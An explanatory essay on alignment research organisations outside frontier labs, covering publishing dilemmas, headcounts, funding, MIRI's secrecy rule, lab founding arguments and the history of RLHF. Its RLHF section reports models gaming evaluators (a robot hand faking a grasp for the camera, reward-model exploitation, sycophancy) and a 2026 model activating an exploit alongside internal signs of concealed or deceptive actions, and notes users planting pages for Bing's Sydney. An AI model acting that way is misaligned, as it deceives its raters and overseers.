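# Alignment research organisations that do not advance AI capabilities: the problems of publishing, talent and funding

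## Alignment research, capabilities research and who employs the researchers

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. One example is checking whether a chatbot behaves as well in ordinary use as it does in tests. Capabilities research is work on making AI systems do more, or do the same things more cheaply, such as by training the same model with half the computing power. Both kinds of research use the same models and programming skills, and the same people often do both.

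Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have most of the money and equipment for both alignment and capabilities research. They include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. An independent organisation is one that does alignment research but neither trains frontier models nor belongs to a company that does. One example is Redwood Research, a small Californian non-profit that studies how to get useful work out of AI systems that nobody fully trusts.

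Three more terms come from arguments about side effects. A capabilities externality is the speed-up of AI capabilities that a piece of safety research causes as a side effect. For example, a group publishes a way to catch a model's reasoning mistakes, and a lab uses it to build a stronger coding assistant sooner. Differential progress means advancing safety faster than capabilities. A lie detector for chatbots would count if it were useless for training better chatbots, but a faster chip that helped safety and product teams equally would not. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the action. If another group would have published the same idea six months later, an estimate of the harm or benefit of publishing it today should count only the effect of having it six months sooner.

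### One result, two labels

After its main training, a language model predicts how a text continues. Given a request for a pancake recipe, it may produce more requests for recipes, because many web pages look like that. Developers correct this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), after which the model usually responds with a recipe. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training makes the original model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly.

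This is both alignment research, because the system now does what its user intends, and capabilities research, because the model can now answer questions usefully and people will pay for it. Both benefits come from the same change to the model, so nobody can give the safety benefit to safety researchers while keeping the commercial benefit from the product team.

Alignment and capabilities research overlap widely. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* (∩ is the mathematical sign for an overlap), a post written mostly for capabilities researchers on an MIT Media Lab alumni site, gives RLHF as the most prominent case of alignment work that also improves capabilities. Its definitions are looser than the ones above, counting better performance on existing tasks as capabilities work and making systems safe and reliable as alignment work. Instruction following easily fits both definitions, as do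 many other topics on the post's list, including factual accuracy, resistance to attack, and ways for people to supervise models that outperform them. The post recommends working on these topics, partly because alignment work can make it possible to launch a product. A reader who thinks AI is moving too fast could see the same list as alignment work with a harmful side effect, faster capabilities progress.

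### Three difficulties

A researcher who finds a flaw in a technique like RLHF and a way to fix it may hesitate to publish. The fix could make AI systems safer, but it could also make them more useful, which would bring in more money and speed up development of the next generation.

The labs also attract researchers with high pay and access to models that outsiders cannot study. Researchers have few other places to work, because independent organisations have been hard to found, staff and keep funded.

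The problems of publishing, talent and funding can each make the others worse. A small non-profit attracts donors and recruits largely through what it publishes, so a group that withholds its results out of caution has less to show them and may stay small. There are few jobs outside the labs, so a researcher who wants to keep working on alignment goes to a lab. The lab can then put useful results straight into its product, which is the outcome the cautious researcher feared. Independent organisations also lose potential founders and managers when researchers leave. A review of about three years of posts on hiring needs in AI safety found a healthy supply of young technical researchers but too few senior ones to mentor them.

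### How many people do this work

The most detailed public headcount dates from September 2025. It covers AI safety, which includes work on misuse and security as well as alignment, and it separates technical research from non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. It measures staff in full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one.

| | 2022 estimate | 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
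| Technical safety staff | about 300 | about 600 |
| Non-technical safety staff | about 100 | about 500 |
| Total | about 400 | about 1,100 |

The technical list has 70 entries, of which 67 or 68 were still active, depending on the count. The non-technical list has between 45 and 49. Going by founding dates, 16 of the 70 technical entries existed by the end of 2020, 40 by the end of 2022 and 65 by the end of 2024. More than half of them have five people or fewer.

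The compiler found organisations with the help of an AI search tool, then estimated each one's headcount from its team page, LinkedIn presence and published work. He called these estimates intuitive guesses. For the curve over time, he assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. On the curve, Google DeepMind therefore has 30 safety researchers in every year since its founding in 2010. One reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the whole field, compared with roughly 50 on the curve, and the compiler agreed that 50 was too high. The same problem affects the fitted growth rates, which are 24% a year for technical organisations and 21% for their staff. The inflated early figures make staff growth look slower than it was.

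Other readers objected to the totals themselves:

- Academics who work on safety without using the name, or without belonging to a safety organisation, are missing. So are many Chinese institutes.
- Some entries are too large. A researcher at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, and one organisation appears twice.
- Each revision of the count has pushed earlier years upwards, as newly discovered groups turn out to have existed all along. One reader reckoned that on this pattern the 2025 figure was 50 to 100% too low, which would put technical staff somewhere between 900 and 1,200.

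The omissions probably outweigh the padding, and a 2026 dataset of conference papers gives some support for that. Its compilers used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three main machine learning conferences. Safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of the total) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), with one of the three conferences still to come that year. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text the compilers could retrieve, only 150 had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder. Most of the growth is therefore coming from people whom a list of safety organisations would miss. However, the boundary of "safety" is fuzzy, and the count can include a narrow paper on fooling an image classifier as well as a paper on deceptive AI.

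The frontier labs Anthropic and OpenAI each employ several times as many people as the 2025 count found in all of AI safety, though the comparison is rough because their totals include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. In 2023, Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to The Information's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had 5,300 employees, five times its size at the end of 2024, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (Yang, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews about the company's stock market filing. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, put the average cost per employee at $106,920 a month. OpenAI had about 4,500 staff in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Tetley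 (2026).

It is hard to establish how many of the labs' employees work on safety. The 2025 count gave Anthropic 40 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, together about one in seven of the technical safety researchers it counted. Readers thought these numbers were low, and one put Google DeepMind's team above 40. The compiler had included only teams that work on safety full time. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a rough tally across the AI companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, which put the people focused on making AI safe at 3.4% of staff (Olson, 2026). Her figure combines about 200 people at OpenAI with a team at Elon Musk's company xAI that reports put at two or three.

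Two counts of OpenAI's safety staff, made about six months apart, give 15 and 200. Hiring may explain some of the gap, but much more of it probably comes from the word "safety", which can cover alignment research, attempts to break a model's safeguards, the removal of abusive users, and policy. Published papers don't show how researchers are split between safety and capabilities either, because the labs don't publish most of their work on making language models more capable.

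### Who can employ an alignment researcher

Researchers can do this work for six kinds of employer, counting self-employment on a grant. These differ mainly in where the money comes from, who supplies the computing power, and which models a researcher may examine. In the table below, an open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and examine. Staff numbers are estimates of technical safety staff from the 2025 count.

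| Employer | Example | Money | Computing power | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Anthropic (40) | Investors and customers | The company's own supply, which safety teams share with product and capabilities teams | Its own models, including unreleased ones |
| Non-profit | METR, which tests what AI models can do (31) | Donations and grants | Rented or donated | Public products and open-weight models; more if a lab agrees |
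| University | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley (10) | Public research grants and philanthropy | University machines, or whatever a grant covers | Mostly public products and open-weight models |
| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute (50) | Public budgets | Publicly funded | Agreements with labs, sometimes before a model's release |
| Startup | Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models (29) | Investors and customers | Rented | Open-weight models, and customers' or labs' models by agreement |
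| Independent researcher | A single person on a grant | One grant, usually for a fixed term | Whatever the grant covers | Public products and open-weight models |

Philanthropic funding for safety research comes from very few sources. In the dataset of conference papers, 120 safety papers credit Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Ten credit the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most credited philanthropic funder. One foundation changing its mind can therefore affect non-profits, university groups and individual researchers at once.

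Researchers need a lab's consent to access its newest models, whoever employs them. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four outside organisations examine its systems: METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors work in a secure environment on the company's premises, under protocols that cover the scope of their work and a disclosure period around publication. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic similarly promises evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. It also proposes to report how it allocates its computing power, which outsiders otherwise have little way of knowing.

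Lab and outside research overlap more than the table suggests. Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers in the conference dataset, but its researchers' names are on 107, because lab staff often mentor or co-write work led by others. MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, was the largest single source of safety papers, with 48. Some mentors work at frontier labs, so a researcher can do a first alignment project under a lab employee without ever having been employed by a lab.

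## Up to 2021: the first alignment institute, and labs founded in the name of safety

The oldest employer of alignment researchers is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first they wanted to speed AI up because, according to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then examined this assumption and decided it was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to making smarter-than-human AI safe.

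MIRI describes itself as the first organisation to work on alignment as a technical problem, more than a decade before anyone called it "alignment". The claim is plausible, because the field was still tiny fifteen years later. In November 2018 MIRI counted only three other dedicated teams: the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the safety teams inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

From about 2006 to 2012 MIRI mostly built an audience. Yudkowsky's essays gave rise to LessWrong, a web forum where much of the debate about alignment still takes place. The institute took its present name in 2013 and moved to mathematics, in particular the theory of how a system should reason about a world it is part of. It developed logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Engineers had no use for it, as MIRI expected.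 The review *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* called MIRI the largest group working purely on the risk that AI destroys humanity.

### The 2018 rule against publishing

In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research, in which engineers wrote software to test the theorists' ideas. Its most ambitious part was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the long series of small automatic corrections that developers use to train nearly all modern AI. The internal workings of systems trained that way are hard to understand, so MIRI wanted a method that would produce understandable systems from the start.

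Outsiders know little more than that because of a rule set out in *2018 Update* (2018) by Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director. Most results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Staff now had to make the case for publishing a result, whereas at most research institutes they would have to make the case for withholding it.

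The reasons start with what MIRI thought its research produced. Soares called it "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Students today are not confused about infinity as mathematicians in 1700 were, because later mathematicians worked out better concepts and passed them on. MIRI hoped to do the same for concepts such as "optimisation", so that whoever built a powerful AI would know how to point it at a goal.

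Soares used two comparisons to explain why such an insight might be dangerous. The first was interval arithmetic, in which a computer calculates an upper and a lower bound for each result instead of a single number. It protects users from rounding errors and speeds nothing up, so its inventor could safely publish. The second was probability theory. Nobody can sort pictures of cats with probability theory alone, but the people who invented machine learning relied on it heavily. Soares thought a good theory of alignment could turn out like either, and that researchers might need five or ten years to find out what an insight led to, so he favoured long delays.

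Soares acknowledged that the argument is weaker if very capable AI is close. A new theory would then have little time to influence capabilities, and most of its effect would come from making existing systems safer. MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time was left, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if time was short.

Another reason he gave was that many researchers flinched away from ideas whose consequences for capabilities they had not yet thought through. At MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, people reported thinking more freely. These reports are the most concrete evidence in the document, but they come from people who already shared the worry, and Soares did not compare what they produced with and without this confidentiality.

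Part of the case for publishing less was that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders takes time, and Soares saw little sign that outsiders got much from the explanations. A reader who thinks the risk of advancing capabilities was negligible could still accept this argument.

Soares expected the costs to be substantial:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
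- It would get less feedback from visitors and from researchers elsewhere.
- Researchers outside would lose ideas that might have helped them.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would itself take effort and strain relations with other people in the field.

He planned to offset the damage to recruitment with workshops, internships and a summer programme, and was not very worried about slowing down outsiders. He thought MIRI would probably suffer the other drawbacks in full, but still predicted a significant net gain in speed.

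### How the research turned out

Two years later the programme was no longer MIRI's main effort. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it at the centre of their work. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the programme and others moved to different experiments. Soares did not know whether it had failed because of the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

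Secrecy may also have contributed, though Soares does not include it in his three explanations. An outside mathematician who had read the work in 2018 might have found a flaw in the theory before MIRI spent two more years on it. Nobody outside MIRI can now settle which of Soares's explanations is right, and other groups cannot easily learn from the failure. The secrecy rule had exceptions. In 2020 MIRI's researchers published a good deal of theory and several comparisons of other people's alignment proposals, although the institute warned that this work was not representative of its research as a whole.

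Recruitment and funding held up better than he had feared, at least while the programme lasted. MIRI (2025) reports that its team was largest and its spending highest, at $7.7 million, in 2020. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $7.7 million that year, well after the rule came in. MIRI might have grown faster without the rule, but it clearly could still recruit and raise money.

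The complaint about secrecy came back when MIRI asked the general public for money in December 2025. A reader commenting on the forum version of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* argued that withholding most of its work might be reasonable for a group with a few large private donors, but was a poor way to raise money from everyone else. A MIRI employee replied that people overestimated how much the institute had withheld out of caution, and that it didn't publish full lists of its output mainly because it wanted donors who would let it experiment. The same employee thought the big research push had produced essentially nothing but had still been "absolutely the right bet".

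That campaign had a target of $6 million. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and a matching grant added $1.6 million. Two further gifts then brought in $12.9 million, including $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, and his fortune also pays for most of Coefficient Giving's work. One or two rich donors who trust an organisation can evidently make up for a shortfall in public donations. The campaign is weak evidence about how secrecy affects funding, though, because by 2025 MIRI was raising money for public advocacy.

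MIRI had made that change in 2023 and announced it at the start of 2024. Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, said MIRI changed because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because after the release of ChatGPT politicians and the public had taken warnings about AI more seriously than it expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described its new top priority as "broad public communication and policy change". MIRI now wants governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

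In a footnote to the announcement, a colleague, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best in the medium and long term. Thiergart expected more from persuading decision-makers at the labs with technical evidence than from regulation within one to three years. By late 2025 MIRI had a communications team of about seven people and a governance team working on questions such as how to monitor AI chips. It had mostly stopped doing technical alignment research, supporting only a small amount, which left researchers with one fewer place to do this work outside the labs.

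### Safety concern inside DeepMind and OpenAI

While MIRI tried to keep its ideas away from people building powerful AI, others with similar fears set out to build it themselves. In the 2018 post that announced the secrecy rule, Soares still recommended the safety teams at two of these labs, OpenAI and DeepMind, as good places to work.

Concern about safety helped to start DeepMind, which was founded in London in 2010 and bought by Google in 2014, but the people who held that concern did not control the company. Shane Legg, a co-founder, was an early member of LessWrong and gave talks before the company existed about the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history by a researcher who later worked at both labs, describes DeepMind in 2018, when Legg had recently set up two teams.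 One worked on technical safety, and the other, which some colleagues nicknamed the "danger team", tried to make progress towards AGI by training AI to control characters in simulated worlds. Both struggled to recruit because few people at DeepMind took AGI seriously, and Ngo's impression was that Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, held almost all the executive power.

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit whose official purpose was to build safe AI and spread the benefits widely. They originally put great weight on spreading the technology itself. The blogger Scott Alexander objected in his 2015 essay *Should AI Be Open?* that if powerful AI is dangerous, giving it to everyone also gives it to careless people. OpenAI later moved some way towards that view. By 2017 its mission page promised formal processes, in the long term, for keeping technologies private when there were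 safety concerns.

### The 2017 grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, at $10 million a year. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but the foundation offered general support, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work. Most of that work was then aimed at advancing the state of the art. Open Philanthropy received no shares, but Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee the company's safety and governance work.

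Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) gives the reasons for the grant. The money mattered less to the foundation than a close relationship with a company that was trying to build transformative AI, was already advancing the field and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It expected such companies to be essential for creating places where people could do good safety research, and for making that research respectable. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research there.

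Open Philanthropy also explained why the grant was so much bigger than its others in the field. If transformative AI came within 20 years, it thought OpenAI would probably have "far more influence over how things play out" than groups that worked only on reducing risk and did not advance the state of the art. This was a discouraging judgement for independent alignment organisations, because Open Philanthropy was their most likely funder. Its grants to MIRI were much smaller. It had earlier given MIRI $500,000, despite "strong reservations" about the research. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a further grant in October 2017 of $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what OpenAI received over the same length of time.

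The page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation had also consulted other safety organisations and AI labs, but the people in that house may not have argued hard against the idea.

Within weeks, Hoffman (2017) objected to the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculating that it exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the amount did not matter much to OpenAI, OpenAI must be getting something else from the deal, most obviously approval. A foundation known for its concern about AI risk was publicly vouching for a company that advanced AI.

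A commenter who later defended the grant partly confirms this. In the discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, the commenter recalled that Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's leaders, had offered the seat casually and would not have minded a refusal. The commenter was rebutting the charge that Open Philanthropy had helped bring OpenAI into existence. This is a fair reply to the charge that the money caused harm, since OpenAI would have gone ahead without it. But Hoffman's point still holds, because an organisation that hardly needed the money had less reason to change its behaviour for it.

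It is hard to establish what the board seat achieved. The same commenter said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the leadership to spend time on them, but that it was difficult to show what would have gone differently without him. Open Philanthropy had listed "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities" as something to check at its yearly reviews, but neither side has since given a clear public example.

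### Anthropic and the case for working at the frontier

In 2021 former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, with Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president. They had left after disagreements about OpenAI's direction, and they described the new company as a safety project. Dario Amodei had led much of OpenAI's work on making language models larger. The founders had developed their argument for building frontier models at a safety company while they were at OpenAI, and it has four steps.

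1. **Safety research needs frontier models.** Some problems cannot be studied on weak systems. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". A model that cannot follow a conversation cannot be corrected through one. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher there, recalled struggling to get language models to obey instructions until the team decided to make the models stronger.
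2. **Frontier models need money.** Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, on 10,000 specialised Nvidia chips. A university group or a non-profit of MIRI's size could not have paid for that.
3. **Money needs products.** Donations would not cover bills that grew with every model. OpenAI set up a company that could take investment, and Microsoft put money in from 2019. Investors expect a return, so the lab has to sell something.
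4. **A careful developer at the front is better than a careless one.** If somebody is going to build very powerful AI anyway, it matters who gets there first and whose habits others copy. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, and that it had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities to have an effect.

Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), made the first step explicit. In a passage that Ngo quotes, it argued that anyone who can work on a problem directly "needs a good excuse for not doing so". Earlier alignment researchers had one, because capable general-purpose AI did not exist and they had to make do with theory or narrow test cases. Large language models had removed that excuse. Anthropic's researchers still had to build the assistant they wanted to study, so the safety project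 began with capabilities work.

The first step holds for some research but not all. Researchers need a capable assistant to learn how people misuse it or whether it deceives them, but the kind of mathematics MIRI did needs no large model. MIRI's failure is weak evidence for the labs' approach, because it was a single programme and Soares did not blame a lack of access to large models. The first step also does not show that the safety researchers' own employer has to build the model, since they could study someone else's if the owner gave them access.

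Most of the disagreement was about the fourth step. Even a careful leading developer speeds up AI progress, which leaves everyone less time to work out how to make AI safe. Its progress also shows competitors what is possible. When Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, he told his new colleagues that they were falling behind on language models, and in 2020 he helped start DeepMind's first large one. According to Ngo, Christiano opposed the strategy of scaling up for the sake of safety while he was at OpenAI, but did so internally. Ngo found very few public discussions of the problem from before ChatGPT, so the objection got much less attention than it deserved. Karnofsky later accepted its premise that, all else being equal, faster AI progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare.

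The founders replied that other companies would build these systems regardless, so a safety-minded lab that stayed out would give up its influence and gain little time. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), a recent defence of this position, explains how such labs could use a lead over their competitors. Until about 2023, Alexander writes, most people in AI safety thought a global pause unlikely and wanted a fallback. If the leading companies took the danger seriously, they could stop just short of superintelligence and spend their whole lead on alignment research, using the very advanced AI they already had. Alexander calls this a dangerous plan and prefers a global pause if one is available.

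For the plan to work, the careful companies must have a lead and be willing to give it up by pausing. Starting another careful company helps only if it can agree with the existing ones on when to stop, because otherwise each has to worry that the others will overtake it during a pause. By 2021 all three of the leading labs had founders who had worried about AI risk from the start, and each could justify its speed by pointing to the other two. The reply therefore justifies one careful lab entering a race among careless ones much better than it justifies founding a third careful one.

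## 2017 to 2023: a safety technique that improved the product

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed RLHF to make AI systems do what people intend, and OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT. This makes RLHF a concrete example in the argument about whether safety-minded researchers speed up the race they worry about. People who know this history well still disagree about whether RLHF brought dangerous AI closer by days or by months, and whether the gain in safety was worth it.

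### How RLHF works

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to high rewards. Somebody has to write a formula for the reward. That is easy for a video game with a score, but nobody knows how to write one for scrambling an egg well. If the formula is rough, the system may find a way to score highly without doing what its designers wanted.

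Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with human judgements. They worked with simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by giving every clip a score. If two clips have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

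exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

If two attempts have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first, and a one-point lead raises that to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. Meanwhile, the system practises to earn higher scores from the reward model, and people compare some of its new attempts, which requires them to look at less than 1% of what it does.

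The best-known result was a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip. It took around 900 human judgements, according to the *Compendium of problems with RLHF* (2023), or about an hour of one person's time. When Christiano and colleagues instead spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, the flip was less elegant. They listed a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings, and wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as one from 2012. Their main contribution was to make that approach work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks.

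Five years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 requests, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors.
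2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same request, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. This took about 33,000 requests.
3. The model answered another 31,000 requests, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

Imitating written answers is ordinary supervised training and needs no reward model. Much of the later dispute is about how good a chatbot OpenAI could have built with supervised training alone.

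### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

The team called the result InstructGPT and made it in three sizes. Raters preferred answers from the smallest version, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text. They still preferred the small InstructGPT when the team put worked examples in GPT-3's prompt to help it follow instructions.

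Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with worked examples 71% of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the source text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers included invented information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. These improvements were also commercially valuable, because a company that can get better answers from a model a hundredth of the size can serve far more customers with the same chips.

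ChatGPT also grew out of WebGPT, a 2021 project that let a GPT model browse the internet. Most of what is publicly known about the connection comes from *What just happened?* by Ngo, who joined OpenAI that year. John Schulman, who worked mainly on reinforcement learning, argued that WebGPT would help safety because a model that can look things up will be more honest. This persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment to join, but a former colleague recalls telling the people involved that it "was obviously not a good theory of impact".

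As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code and some techniques from InstructGPT. Someone on the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web", because WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the RLHF, and ChatGPT dropped the unreliable browsing. This is one insider's recollection of another's remark, though Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, also thinks Schulman's team built ChatGPT.

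At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which was later important for Google's Gemini. Demis Hassabis had expected it to fail because the method seemed too easy, and said afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic also trained an assistant with RLHF but held it back from release. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### What RLHF does not fix

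RLHF trains a model to produce what raters approve of, and raters can be wrong or easy to fool. The *Compendium of problems with RLHF* points to an early warning from the 2017 research, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the person watching as if it were holding the object. Language models can do something similar. Larger models trained with RLHF were more sycophantic, meaning they were more likely to agree with whatever opinion the user seemed to hold.

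The reward model adds errors of its own, because it only approximates the raters' judgements. OpenAI once trained a language model to produce text with a positive tone. Text about wedding parties scored best, so the model steered towards a wedding whatever the prompt. Developers limit this by penalising a model for straying too far from its starting point, but they choose the size of the penalty mostly by judgement.

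A third weakness is that many different sets of internal rules would produce the same approved answers in training, but may lead to very different behaviour in situations that never came up there. Raters can't compare two attempts at a task where a single failure would be a disaster. According to the compendium, some everyday failures would probably fade as models improved, but this one was less likely to.

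Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT still invented facts and accepted false premises, and showed no significant improvement on tests of bias. They also wrote that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

Developers have since changed the method without removing the underlying problem. Anthropic handed much of the judging to AI models, which avoids some human errors but leaves people further from the decision. Its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview shows that a capable system can still act in ways its raters would not knowingly approve. In a passage that a reader quotes under *What just happened?*, Anthropic describes the model writing a line of configuration that activated an exploit, while researchers could see internal activity that they associate with "concealed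 or deceptive actions". Someone who judged only the finished text might well have missed this. Anthropic's training involves much more than RLHF, so the behaviour can't be blamed on RLHF alone.

### Christiano's defence

*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), published less than two months after ChatGPT came out, defended Christiano's decision to work on the technique. He had left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

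Before 2017, he wrote, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had no interest in what might go wrong if it worked. He expected simple RLHF to run into serious problems with very capable systems, but wanted to build it anyway so that researchers could study those problems and work on better methods. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges, and which needs much of the same machinery. He also thought that a safety community that avoided anything useful would never learn to put its ideas into practice.

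He gave three reasons for thinking the harm was small. RLHF did not matter much commercially, because imitation worked nearly as well. As RLHF came to matter more, other people would have developed it anyway. And holding it back would have created an overhang, unused potential that somebody would later exploit all at once.

When pressed in the comments, Christiano said that the best argument against his work's value was that it came too early. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small models, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. On this argument, researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on ideas that suit small models. That weakens his case considerably, since the main reason for starting early was to prepare for better methods.

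### How much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the post appeared, replied first. He was baffled by the claim that RLHF mattered little commercially, since he saw it as roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a lot between the two. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to its free and simple chat interface, and to how little the public knew about recent progress. He thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

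Ngo disputes this in *What just happened?*, quoting the InstructGPT finding that raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model to one with 175 billion. He mistakenly adds in brackets that the larger model had been through supervised training. Ouyang and colleagues used a supervised model as the baseline in their main chart, but the larger model in this finding was GPT-3 without any fine-tuning. The result shows the combined effect of imitation and RLHF, so it can't show what RLHF added.

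A less famous but more useful figure from the same paper is that InstructGPT won about 73% of its comparisons with the supervised baseline. Christiano co-wrote the paper, but "nearly as well" is a generous description of the baseline's performance.

One objection is that the model had learned to please the particular people who judged it. Ngo, who credits Beth Barnes with this point, accepted that it could make the effect much smaller. The paper partly answers the objection by reporting that new raters, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did.

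Habryka and Ngo also cite Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which gave some users hostile and bizarre answers. If Microsoft built Sydney without RLHF, it shows how a chatbot could behave without the technique. Ngo states as fact that Microsoft didn't use RLHF, but this was a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen when Habryka first raised it in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself in a way that Google's LaMDA, also trained without RLHF, did not. Sydney could also search the web, and users planted pages for it to find.

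OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised methods and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF, which makes the two models a cleaner comparison, though not a perfect one. Christiano had seen tests that showed a real but modest difference between them. One commenter who had tried to hold conversations with the older model found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. But OpenAI may have used different data for the two models, and the older one also relied on human feedback, because it had learned from answers that people rated highly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if nobody had worked on the idea.

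Christiano probably underrated how much RLHF improved the quality of answers. RLHF's effect on ChatGPT's popularity is much less certain. Raters who compare two answers side by side notice differences that a first-time user of a free chatbot might not, and no experiment has separated the effect of the interface from that of the training.

### Whether others would have done it

Christiano was sure that somebody would have used RLHF eventually. He argued that Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, would have tried it or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was himself motivated by safety. He wanted an example from a lab with no links to Christiano's circle, and knew of none. He said a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without one. The gap was actually nearly two and a half years, which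 strengthens his point.

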